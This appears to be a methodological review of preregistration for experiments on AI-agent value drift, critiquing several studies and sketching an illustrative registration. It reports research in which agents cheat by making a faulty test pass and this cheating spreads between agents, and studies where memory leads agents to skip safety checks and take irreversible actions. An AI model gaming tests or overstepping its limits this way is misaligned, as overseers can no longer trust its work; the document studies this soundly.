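Tallam saved the rule to the project's repository on 16 April 2026, two days before running the pilot. The script that evaluated the results applied a weaker rule, under which one passing ratio out of four was enough to approve the larger follow-up study. Tallam corrected the script 42 seconds after saving the verdict. The mistake made no difference because all four ratios passed, but if only one model had passed, the script would have approved a study that the written rule blocked.

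Tallam describes the preregistration as "self-asserted" because the repository was private and no independent service had recorded the date of the rule. Tallam has since deposited the files in Zenodo, a public archive. Readers can now read the rule, but they still have to trust its date, because Git, the software that manages the repository, accepts whatever date the author's computer supplies. For the follow-up, Tallam plans to send a hash of the plan to a public timestamp service before the first run. A hash is a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if the file does.

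The follow-up will collect 2,700 responses from three models, with three task areas, six conditions, five random seeds and ten tasks. The registered plan had four models from three families, and Tallam logged the reduction to three models from two families as a deviation. The new design makes embedding distance the primary metric and adds a condition in which inert text of the same length replaces the notes.

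Another new condition restores the self-description and removes the notes. Because the models retain nothing between calls, the prompt is then identical to the control prompt. One registered rule divides the drift in this condition, which will be close to zero, by the drift in the edit-only condition, and requires a result below 1. Tallam acknowledges that this rule is bound to pass and has added a second ratio, which divides the reverted drift by the same near-zero number. However, almost any effect of the notes on the wording would make that ratio large. The comparison with inert text will be more informative. But to test whether memory preserves an edit, the agents would need to write their own notes under each self-description.

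### Fifteen plans and a choice of five probes

Ding and colleagues committed to more for ContextEcho, their benchmark of the effect of long coding sessions on a model's persona. They gave 23 models the text of one real session up to each of 12 points, and at each point asked 25 questions, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. For comparison, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard assistant. They defined drift as the average rating after filler minus the average after the real session.

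The main analysis uses only five of the 25 probes, those about the model as a programmer. Seventeen of the 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points on these five. Effects were smaller on the full set for 22 of the 23 models. For six models that drifted clearly, the published category averages imply a drift of about 0.43 points over all 25 probes, compared with 0.61 for the five.

Ding and colleagues chose the five primary probes because they are closest to the coding setting, which is reasonable. They didn't simply pick the category with the largest effect, since questions about the model's relationship with the user gave a larger one (0.63). No model drifted in the opposite direction on the full set of 25 probes, so the evidence that drift occurs doesn't depend on the choice of probes, but the estimated size of the drift does. The researchers say they fixed the models, positions, question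 wordings and analysis plan in advance. They don't say whether they also registered the choice of the five primary probes, so the result for all 25 deserves at least as much weight as the result for the five.

Of the 15 registration documents, 13 have lock dates between 23 and 29 April 2026, and the other two are unsigned drafts dated 29 April. But the researchers collected the data for four Anthropic models between 11 and 22 April, before the earliest lock date. This conflicts with their statement that they fixed the main plan before collecting data, unless an earlier version of the plan existed. Without those four models, 14 of the remaining 19 still drifted by at least 0.30 points, so the conclusion that drift is common holds.

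Ding and colleagues published a hash of every document but note that hashes can't show that a plan came before its data. They also disclose that they did not separately register several analyses, including the one that follows drift through the session and the replication in two other sessions.

Preregistering a single judge stops researchers from picking the most favourable one afterwards, but the judge they commit to may still be an outlier. In a larger experiment with 57 sessions, the primary judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found an average drift of about 0.17 points in Claude Sonnet 5. The other four judges gave lower estimates, down to −0.12, and the consensus across all five was 0.04.

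The same experiment tested whether drift changes after compaction, when the software replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary. The researchers had specified in advance that they would treat a change of less than 0.08 points in either direction as not meaningful. The estimated change was −0.03, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.019, which is within that range. But the average drift was only about 0.17 points, so compaction could have removed more than 40% of it and still have met this standard.

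Some of the benchmark's early results came from only five responses per condition, one for each probe, and changed sign when the researchers collected 125. DeepSeek V3 first appeared to drift by −1.00 points, meaning that it sounded more like an assistant after the real session. With the larger sample, the estimates from two judges were 0.44 and 0.54. Claude Haiku 4.5's result under a GPT-5 judge went from −0.20 to 0.82. Ding and colleagues report all of these figures, but in this comparison of judges they repeated only the two results that most clearly contradicted their main finding. Repeating only contradictory results tends to remove those that arose by chance, while leaving chance results that support the main finding uncorrected. Repeating a random selection would have avoided this bias.

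Another of their registered experiments tested whether a short reminder of the assistant's identity, with an example of correct formatting, made models follow new formatting instructions, such as producing a table with exact column headings. The researchers had already found that this reminder made models sound like assistants again. The plan fixed the comparisons and the rule for interpreting them. It also included a better comparison condition, a placebo reminder with the same structure but no mention of identity.

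Compliance was 82.1% with no reminder, 90.2% with the real reminder and 89.4% with the placebo. The registered test of the real reminder against no reminder gave a p-value of 0.073 after Holm correction. The placebo worked almost as well as the real reminder, so even a significant result would not have shown that the identity message mattered.

### Seventeen experiments on the spread of cheating

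Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, registered a series of experiments on whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed, and were told not to write code that got around the tests. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by making the faulty test pass. Many agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions.

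Before each of the 17 experiments, Vaid saved a protocol that fixed the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons and analysis code. Vaid chose the sample sizes using simulations based on the rates in earlier experiments. Most experiments used 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems. Fixing the number in advance prevents a researcher from adding agents until a result becomes significant. The primary outcome was usually whether an automatic detector flagged a submission as cheating and an AI reader, unaware of the condition, confirmed it.

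Vaid also registered a prediction interval for each hypothesis. Suppose 60 of 84 agents had cheated in an earlier experiment under the same condition. Allowing for chance in both experiments, the 95% prediction interval for a new group of 84 would be about 48 to 70 cheaters. If 80 cheated, the prediction would be wrong even if the difference from a control group was highly significant. Prediction intervals therefore test whether the researcher can forecast the size of an effect as well as its direction. The main article doesn't report how many results fell inside their intervals.

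In the main comparison, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the OpenAI models and both open-weight models showed this effect, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid applied Holm's correction to the comparisons within each experiment, but not across experiments. If none of the effects were real and the experiments were independent, the series would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false finding. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a significance threshold of about 0.3% per experiment instead of 5%. The main effect would easily meet that threshold. A smaller effect probably would not. In that experiment, an anonymous example of a working cheat raised cheating from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, and a rough test gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.03. Correcting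 across experiments matters mainly if someone picks the most striking of the 17 results for a headline.

Some claims rest on few programming problems, and neither correction addresses this. To test whether cheating spreads through large organisations, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. On one problem, when honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On the only other problem, agents followed the rule in all 3,055 observations, counting each agent once per round. The evidence that cheating spreads through large networks therefore comes from one problem, and adding agents would not change that.

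Two of the experiments are especially relevant to value drift because they tested whether the effect lasted. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. With 168 agents in each condition, the 95% interval for that seven-point difference runs from roughly −3 to 17 percentage points. The notes may have passed on a small effect or none, but they clearly did not pass on most of the effect seen within the same conversation.

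Vaid discloses several changes between experiments. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that the detector flagged were cases of cheating. After Vaid revised the detector, the figure was above 99% in the next six experiments. The last experiment counted every submission that passed the faulty test, as its protocol had specified, so its rates are not strictly comparable with the others. Vaid planned the combined analysis after the experiments had finished but before fitting any combined model, and treats only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory. As with Tallam's pilot, the protocols were in the project's own repository. Vaid will release them when the article is published, and readers cannot check their dates until then.

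### When researchers change the plan

Public registries let readers trace changes to a plan without relying on the researchers to mention them. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), run by the American Economic Association, shows the old and new wording side by side with the time of each update. One entry describes a study of AI decision-makers with 40 runs per condition, or up to 80 under a preregistered stopping rule. On 1 February 2026, the researchers cut the planned number of human participants from 200–250 to 100–150, depending on funding.

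A change can follow the registered rules and still narrow the conclusion. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* reports two changes made after pilot data came in. One experiment was meant to include another company's agent, to check whether it also had a type of breakdown seen in long tasks. The agent didn't break down in any of 120 pilot runs, so the registered stopping rule removed it from the study. This saved money but left the experiment with no model that was free of the problem. Similarly, a drift study that dropped every model with a stable pilot would show only how drift behaves in models already known to drift. The other change was harmless. The plan called for a sample of 200 breakdowns, but only 106 existed, so the study examined them all.

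Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, studied how agents divide a limited number of noisy measurements between testing new candidates and repeating earlier tests. They registered each later change to their design before collecting the data it affected. One change limited repeat tests, but they withdrew it after trial runs because the agents responded by proposing new candidates that were mostly invalid.

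The registered analysis could also have misled Karim and Keon. It showed GPT-6.1 Sol choosing better protein variants than a simple scripted rule, by 0.28 points (interval 0.06 to 0.53). But the model had chosen the same variant in 12 of its 30 runs, and the analysis counted these as independent successes. In an unregistered check, they allowed for the repetition and the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.74. They report both results and call the lead uncertain.

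Karim and Keon's original study registered six comparisons to test whether different prompts improved the agents' final choices. Only one was significant after Holm's correction, an improvement of 0.070 points for DeepSeek V3.1 with an adjusted p-value of 0.0075. They then registered a replication with 120 new random seeds, and the improvement fell to 0.008 points, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.052. The first estimate was probably too large because it was the only one of six to pass the significance threshold, and the true effect may be zero.

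## Does preregistration constrain anyone when a run costs pennies?

Preregistration limits what researchers can claim more than what they can do. They may still run extra analyses or change their plan, but anyone who compares the plan with the paper can see which tests they chose in advance. If a team registers the security scale as its main measure and then reports a change in honesty, readers can see that honesty was one of sixty measures that could have shifted by chance. If the team does report security, the p-value keeps its usual meaning, because the team would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

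A registered plan doesn't improve the measurements. A team could register an analysis that treats 4,000 responses from eighty agents as independent, and registering it wouldn't lower the inflated false-positive rate. Registration also doesn't help if the agents with memory have longer prompts than those in the reference arm, or if questionnaire answers don't predict what an agent does.

### Evidence from research on people

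Several papers have checked whether registered studies report fewer successes. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined registered reports in psychology, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,006 papers in sports science.

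| Research | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Heart trials | 8% (2 of 25) | 57% (17 of 30) |
| Psychology, registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, ordinary preregistration | 69% | 68% |
| Sports science | 45% | 57% |

All 25 of the heart trials published from 2000 on had been registered before publication, and none of the 30 earlier ones had. The most direct evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials' other outcomes. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, so almost half could have reported a success if they had been free to choose the outcome. Chance alone could produce that many, because a trial of a treatment that does nothing has about a 48% chance of finding at least one significant benefit among 26 independent secondary outcomes.

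Kaplan and Irvin say their data can't show that registration caused the decline. Over the same period, ordinary medical care improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the funding institute became more involved in running the trials. Fewer of the later trials also measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or artery width (4 of 25, compared with 16 of the 30 earlier trials, by a rough count from the paper's list). That change doesn't explain the decline, because among trials that mainly counted deaths or illnesses, the number showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

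The timing of registration is a bigger problem. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most of them probably registered after they had started. Registration could have limited which outcomes the researchers emphasised, but in those trials it probably did not fix the plan before data existed.

Registered reports differ from standard papers in more than registration. Journals can't reject them for a disappointing result, and reviewers can improve the design before the study begins. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports much higher for rigour than 57 standard papers on similar topics. The gap between 44% and 96% therefore reflects the whole publishing format, and perhaps also the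 kinds of hypotheses that researchers choose to test in registered reports.

The matched comparison by van den Akker and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of registration, and it found almost no difference. Vaccaro cites it among the evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results, but neither difference was significant. Nor does it show that registration is useless. If 68% of unregistered results are positive, the study's 99% confidence interval allows for a rate of about 55% to 79% among preregistered studies. The researchers also counted only the registered hypotheses in one group but nearly every reported test in the other. Careful researchers may be more likely to register, which would make the two groups differ even if registration had no effect.

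### Plans that researchers did not follow

Registration can constrain researchers only if someone compares the plan with the paper. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) did this for 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two studies followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each made at least one change without fully disclosing it, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12). Claesen and colleagues left out another 11 plans because they couldn't identify the final version of four and the other seven lacked basic details such as the sample size or the analysis.

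Many deviations are harmless. One team tested 81 children instead of 80 and said so. Changing the hypothesis is more serious, and it seems to be common in sports science. Bennett and colleagues looked at 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis and found that 93 (69%) had registered a different hypothesis or none. This may be one reason registration made so little difference in that field.

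Even prominent advocates of preregistration have failed to follow a plan. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues, including the head of the Center for Open Science, published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* reporting that 16 newly discovered effects replicated at a rate of 86%. They credited practices such as preregistration and large samples. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Jessica Hullman, who reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). According to the notice, the researchers had not preregistered the measures and analyses behind the paper's main claim, although they said they had, and they had chosen some of them with knowledge of the data.

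In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the critique that prompted the investigation, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer explain that the project was originally meant to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists study them. The results didn't support that idea, and replicability became the main outcome. An earlier version of the critique, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), adds that the design was observational. With that design, even a registered analysis could not have shown that the recommended practices caused the high replication rate.

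The project's public files still helped, because critics could check the paper against them. The paper said the pilot studies were preregistered too, but Hullman looked for those plans and found only a handful. Such checks depend on outsiders taking the time to read the files, and the journal's investigation took more than seven months.

### When an experiment costs a dollar

The cost of recruiting and paying participants limits how often researchers can repeat an experiment on people. John Horton, Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning argued in 2023 that preregistration makes sense because of those costs and adds little without them. As Vaccaro quotes them, when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs $1, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Others argue that publishing the code is enough, since sceptical readers can cheaply rerun the experiment.

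Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary. If nothing has changed, a researcher needs an average of twenty independent attempts to get a p-value below 0.05. At the prices Horton and colleagues mention, that would cost $20 and take ten minutes. Repeating the published experiment would usually expose such a fluke, but not a result that depends on an unusual prompt, because the same prompt would produce it again. A reader would have to try other prompts to discover the problem, and Vaccaro doubts that many reviewers have the time or money. Vaccaro also points out that registration is now widely endorsed for reanalyses of published studies, even though they cost almost nothing.

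A drift study costs more than pennies because eighty agents have to work for four weeks. But once researchers have saved the agents' final states, they can ask copies new questions within minutes, and regrading old answers takes even less effort. The questions and grading rules are therefore the easiest parts to adjust until drift appears, so researchers should register them before the four weeks begin.

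Vaccaro's template for registering experiments with AI agents covers these choices. Researchers give the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the instructions for any AI grader, and the rules for handling refusals and malformed answers. If they plan to test several models or prompts, they list them all in advance and report every result. They may use a pilot study to decide part of the design, but only under a rule they have already registered, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy exceeds 90%.

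The template also requires researchers to disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Suppose a team tries fifteen prompts and registers the one that showed the most drift. If memory has no effect and the fifteen tests are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will be significant. Testing the chosen prompt on new agents would give a valid p-value, but readers would still need to know about the other fourteen prompts before concluding that memory causes drift in general.

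None of this stops a researcher from running the whole study, seeing a significant result and registering the plan afterwards. The template asks researchers to confirm that they haven't started collecting data, but Vaccaro acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie, and a timestamp on the plan wouldn't expose them. A trial run with people would be hard to hide because it would involve participants, payments and usually an ethics committee, whereas a trial run with AI agents may leave no trace except a charge on the researcher's own account.

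### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to close this loophole. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it and the rules for which future models are eligible. When a company releases the first eligible model, they run the registered analysis on it. They can't have tried the analysis on that model beforehand, because it wasn't available. The rules must be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies, so they might name model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score.

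The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where they knew there was no effect. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the true share should be zero. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The second day should have been lower about half the time. The researchers counted a result as a successful manipulation, or "hack", if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

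The researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. One configuration included a hint that polished or generic writing might be a sign of AI, and others changed the randomness of the answers or put ten items in one prompt. For every hack, they checked whether the same configuration also worked on the next model released.

| Task | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Share that failed (95% interval) |
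|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% (53.5% to 87.5%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% (58.2% to 83.7%) |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%, and all seven involve the same pair of models.

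Chance could explain most of the result for the food diaries. A model that chose between the days by coin toss would pick the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such flukes would disappear in an independent repeat. The published results fit this explanation. Of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration, 44 (24%) were hacks. A configuration that had hacked one model also hacked the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), hardly more often than one picked at random would. Only two of the 184 combinations reached 59%, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 100 pairs.

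As intended, the protocol removed nearly all the advantage of searching for a hack in this task. But a repeat on the same model with new diaries might have worked equally well. Thomas and colleagues found that the next model detected real effects about as often as a repeat on the same model did, but they did not make that comparison for false effects.

Some manipulations of the peer-review task seem to have had a more lasting effect. Only 23 of 197 usable combinations (12%) were hacks, but 6 of those 23 (26%) also worked on the next model. A researcher who reused a hack would therefore have been about twice as likely to succeed on the next model as one who chose a combination at random. Four of the six lasting hacks used prompts containing ten reviews.

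Simply waiting for a newer model would not help, because the researcher could search again. At least one configuration hacked four of the six models released after the registration. A researcher could also privately register many plans and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that registries make this harder. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes every plan public after a set period. The wait for the next eligible model is short, with a median of about ten days.

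### Whether the next model is a fair test of drift

Thomas and colleagues used models to measure peer reviews written by people. The reviews stay the same when the model changes, so a result that disappears with a new model was probably an error. A drift study measures the models themselves, and a new model may really behave differently. For example, the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested barely drifted under pressure that had made older ones drift.

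A failed confirmation on the next model is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose half of a laboratory's exploratory findings are real, and its confirmation study has an 80% chance of detecting a drift that is present. If the laboratory tests new agents on the same model and finds nothing, the original drift still has a 17% chance of being real. If it tests the next model instead, and only 60% of real drifts also occur there, that chance rises to 35%. In both cases, a successful confirmation would mean at least a 95% chance that the drift is real.

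The next-model protocol is better suited to claims about language models in general, which ought to hold for a new model. It also suits the AI grader in a drift study, because the grader is a measuring instrument. Researchers could keep the agents on the original model, save their answers and register that the first eligible grader released afterwards will score them. This would prevent them from choosing the grader that showed the most drift. They would still need to check the new grader's scores against human ones, because it might be biased. Any chance difference between the two arms would also remain, because the new grader would score the same answers.

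### New agents, unseen questions and other laboratories

Other kinds of confirmation keep the model fixed. The table compares them with the next-model protocol.

| Confirmation | Removes chance differences between the original agents? | Exposes questions chosen because they showed drift? | Prevents a secret trial run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agents, same questions | Yes | No | No |
| Same agents, held-out questions | No | Yes | Only if someone else keeps the questions |
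| Independent laboratory with new agents | Yes | Only if it writes its own questions | Mostly |
| Next eligible model | Yes | Partly | Yes |

New agents are the simplest choice, provided that the company still offers the same version of the model. They protect against flukes, but a team could secretly run three batches and register the plan for the most favourable one. This would be expensive, since each batch involves four weeks of work, but it need not take longer than a single batch because all three can run at the same time.

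Held-out questions, which the researchers don't use while exploring, can show that an apparent drift in security was only a response to the wording of a few items. They work best with new agents, because any chance difference between the arms would carry over if the original agents were reused.

An independent laboratory has less reason to want a particular result, and the original team can't discard the laboratory's runs. But if the laboratory copies the original code and prompts, it will also copy their flaws, such as longer prompts for the agents with memory. If it builds its own version, a successful replication is more convincing, but a failure could be due to any of the differences between the two versions.

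Researchers can combine these methods to get the main benefit of the next-model protocol without changing the model. A second laboratory would write new questions about the registered values and keep them secret until the new agents had finished their four weeks of work, so the first team couldn't try them out beforehand. The first team could still test the agents on its own questions and drop an unpromising batch, so it would have to register the number of agents before they started work and then give the second laboratory every agent's saved state.

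## What would a preregistered primary outcome for value drift look like?

A study with sixty measures can rest its main claim on one result, the primary outcome. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), a trial that names a single primary outcome in advance does not need to correct for multiple outcomes when testing its main claim.

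A primary outcome has to specify what researchers measure, how they turn an agent's answers into one score, and how and when they compare the arms.

### Why a questionnaire score is a poor choice

In the running example, scores on the security scale rose 0.20 points more in the agents with memory than in the reference arm (p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected). Suppose the team plans a new study to test whether memory makes agents put security first. Models' stated preferences are an unreliable guide to their behavior, so the same questionnaire, though easy to reuse, may not answer that question.

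Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured five models' preferences among 72 possible recipients of donations, then examined each model's behaviour in separate conversations. A model's preferences correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with its advice about which of two recipients a user should support. Models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

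Preferences predicted performance much less well. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. Even in the model with the strongest relationship, a correlation of 0.64, accuracy was 89.5% for the most preferred recipients and 88.9% for the least preferred. With 9,427 questions per recipient, a tiny difference can be highly statistically significant, so a registration also needs to specify the smallest change that would matter.

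Other kinds of questionnaire have the same weakness. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses 300 items written for language models, on habits such as flattery and needless refusal. Only self-reported verbosity matched behaviour, so the mismatch isn't simply due to using questionnaires designed for people. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares standard tests of preferences with choices in strategic games. In the tests, models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment than they did in the games.

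The team should therefore use an index of actions as its primary outcome and keep the questionnaire as a secondary one.

### Choosing the index

The index should cover changes that could do serious harm, such as changes in how agents handle passwords and personal data, rather than changes like greater talkativeness, which is rarely dangerous. Agents that become less protective of passwords and personal data may leak them, while agents that become more protective may override instructions their employer is entitled to give.

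The tasks in the index should also be about equally serious. The FDA guidance describes a trial of a kidney drug whose primary outcome was whichever of three events happened first. A doubling of a blood marker of poor kidney function made up 52% of these first events, kidney failure 19% and death 29%. A treatment could improve such an outcome mainly by preventing the least serious event. An index that mixed leaked passwords with untidy file names would have the same problem.

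Researchers also need to know the index's noise floor before the study begins. They can measure it by testing unchanged agents twice. They should check that the baseline score leaves room for the index to rise or fall. If agents already protect passwords in 98% of tasks, the index can hardly rise.

Finally, the index should respond to a change that the researchers introduce deliberately. Dabas and colleagues did this with stored notes about a user's impatience or thrift, which made agents' tool settings much worse. But they had refined their scenarios over several attempts to make the effect as large as possible. An index that detects such a change may still miss a smaller one, so a study that passes this check still needs a large enough sample. The check must also be able to fail, unlike the planned condition in Tallam's follow-up, where drift is zero by construction.

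### Predicting the direction

A prediction is easier to prove wrong if it includes a direction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) provide a basis for predicting one in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row under a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, some agents had to export customer records with personal details intact, under an authorised agreement, while others had to anonymise them. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments against the instruction, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about large fines.

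The study covered three pairs of values and three models, with ten runs per experiment. GPT-5 mini drifted towards security or privacy in all three pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in two. When GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency before security and comments argued the opposite, it broke the instruction in every run by the ninth task. Both models rarely drifted away from security or privacy. But Grok Code Fast 1 gave up privacy when the comments argued for more useful data, so a directional prediction has to name the model.

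Agents also encounter security reminders in ordinary work, such as code reviewers' comments, and agents with memory can store them. This suggests that memory will make agents put security first more often, but that is an extrapolation, because in these experiments the comments were still in the code when the agents acted. A memory study tests whether agents still act on comments they read weeks earlier.

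Some evidence also supports the opposite prediction. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), notes from harmless interactions led agents to skip safety checks and take irreversible actions without asking the user. The coding agent in *Your Agent May Misevolve* refused far fewer requests for harmful code after it accumulated memory. The team should therefore register the prediction of a rise but use a two-sided test.

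The index could also rise because a prompt full of notes makes agents neglect their instructions. They would then break insecure instructions more often without caring more about security. To guard against this, researchers can instruct the agent to take the protective option in half of the test tasks and the less protective option in the other half. The index counts protective choices in both halves, so general neglect would raise the score in one half and lower it in the other. The two effects would cancel if they were equally large.

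### An illustrative registration

The registration below illustrates how much a plan has to specify in advance. Nobody has run the study it describes. A real registration would attach every prompt, task and script in full.

| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Memory from ordinary work makes agents take the protective option more often |
| Model | GPT-OSS-120B on the team's own computers, at temperature 1.0, with a hash of the weights |
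| Agents | 70 per arm, assigned at random, each with its own fictional employer and its own random sequence of 200 tasks |
| Memory arm | After each task, the agent writes a summary of up to 150 words; at each step, the software retrieves the three most relevant summaries |
| Reference arm | The software deletes each summary and supplies three neutral notes of the same length instead |
| Prompts | The full text of the standing instructions, the summary instructions and all test tasks |
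| Index | The "security-first index": the percentage of 50 test tasks in which the agent takes the protective option |
| Index items | Ten tasks on each of five topics: storing passwords, rechecking logins, anonymising records, confirming callers' identities and limiting access to files |
| Weights | Two percentage points per task, so each topic counts for a fifth |
| Time points | Before the first work task and after four weeks, using copies of each agent that the team then discards |
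| Primary outcome | The average change in the memory arm minus the average change in the reference arm |
| Direction | A positive difference |
| Smallest change of interest | 10 percentage points, or five of the 50 tasks |
| Scoring | A script looks for the protective action in the agent's code and tool calls; refusing an insecure instruction counts as protective, but an empty reply or failed task does not |
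| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B, with fixed weights and a fixed prompt, classifies only the replies that contain no code or tool call |
| Blinding | The judge sees replies in random order, without the agent's notes, arm or test date; the analyst sees the arms only as A and B |
| Exclusions | None after random assignment |
| Missing runs | The team retries technical failures up to three times but never retries refusals; if an agent crashes for good, the team tests its last saved state |
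| Test | Welch's t-test on one change score per agent, two-sided, at the 5% level |
| Measurement checks | The index must respond to planted notes, and the judge must agree with human raters on at least 90% of 200 random replies |
| Decision rule | No conclusion if a check fails; otherwise drift if p < 0.05; otherwise no important average change if the 90% interval lies between −10 and 10 points; otherwise inconclusive |

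The five topics replace five of the battery's 25 refusal categories, so the study still has sixty measures. Because the model is open-weight, no company can update it halfway through the study, but the result will apply only to that model. The fictional employers give each agent a different history, so the study doesn't test the effect of just one particular set of memories.

The exact prompts matter because small changes to them can have a larger effect than the one under study. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports an attempt to reduce the harm from memory by telling the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules. This raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, a bigger change than the ten points registered here.

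The arms also have to work at the same time on tasks from the same pool. In part of *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that handle a stream of tasks, unsafe behaviour rose over time in agents both with and without memory because the emails they received changed. A researcher who compared only the first and last weeks would have wrongly attributed the rise to memory.

The script in the illustration looks for a positive sign of protection, such as code that fetches the password from secure storage. This avoids a weakness in the work by Saebo and colleagues. They found pattern matching more reliable than an AI judge, but in one experiment their script recorded a violation whenever an expected password was missing from the code, so an agent that failed the task could appear to have put security first. They suspect that some violations without any pressure were failures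 of ability.

Blinding prevents expectations from influencing the results. According to an FDA guideline on control groups, knowing who received a treatment can affect how researchers assess outcomes, whose results they include and which analysis they choose. Some replies may still mention earlier work and reveal that the agent has a memory, so the script gives the judge only each reply's final decision.

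Missing answers can be common enough to change a result. When Slama and colleagues studied refusals to give donation advice, one model failed to give a valid answer within 100 attempts in 37% of cases. They counted each such case as 101 attempts, then repeated the analysis without those cases or any others from that model. The other four models still showed the same pattern. In the drift study, testing an agent's last saved state avoids most missing data. If a state is lost, the team can fill in the least favourable possible scores and show whether the conclusion still holds.

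A decision rule should also cover results that point in different directions. Slama and colleagues registered that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence that it generalises, three as moderate and four or more as strong. With no real effects and independent tests, two or more models would pass the 0.025 threshold only about 0.6% of the time. But the rule counts the models that support the hypothesis without subtracting any that contradict it. The illustrative study avoids this problem because it has only one model and one primary outcome.

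### How many agents each design needs

The number of agents needed in each arm is approximately

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the arms in standard deviations. z₁ depends on the significance threshold and is 1.960 for a two-sided threshold of 0.05. z₂ depends on power and is 0.842 for 80% power. If the agents' changes have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the smallest change of interest, 10 points, is a d of 10/20 = 0.5. The formula then becomes 8 × (z₁ + z₂)².

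| Design | Threshold for each test | Calculation | Agents per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One primary outcome | 0.05 | 8 × (1.960 + 0.842)² = 62.8 | 63 |
| Three primary outcomes, any of which would count | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | 8 × (2.394 + 0.842)² = 83.8 | 84 |
| All sixty measures, any of which would count | 0.05/60 = 0.00083 | 8 × (3.341 + 0.842)² = 140.0 | 140 |
| Two primary outcomes, both of which must change | 0.05 | 8 × (1.960 + 1.282)² = 84.1 | 85 |

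The formula uses the normal distribution, so its results are slightly below the t-test figures of 64 and 143 given earlier.

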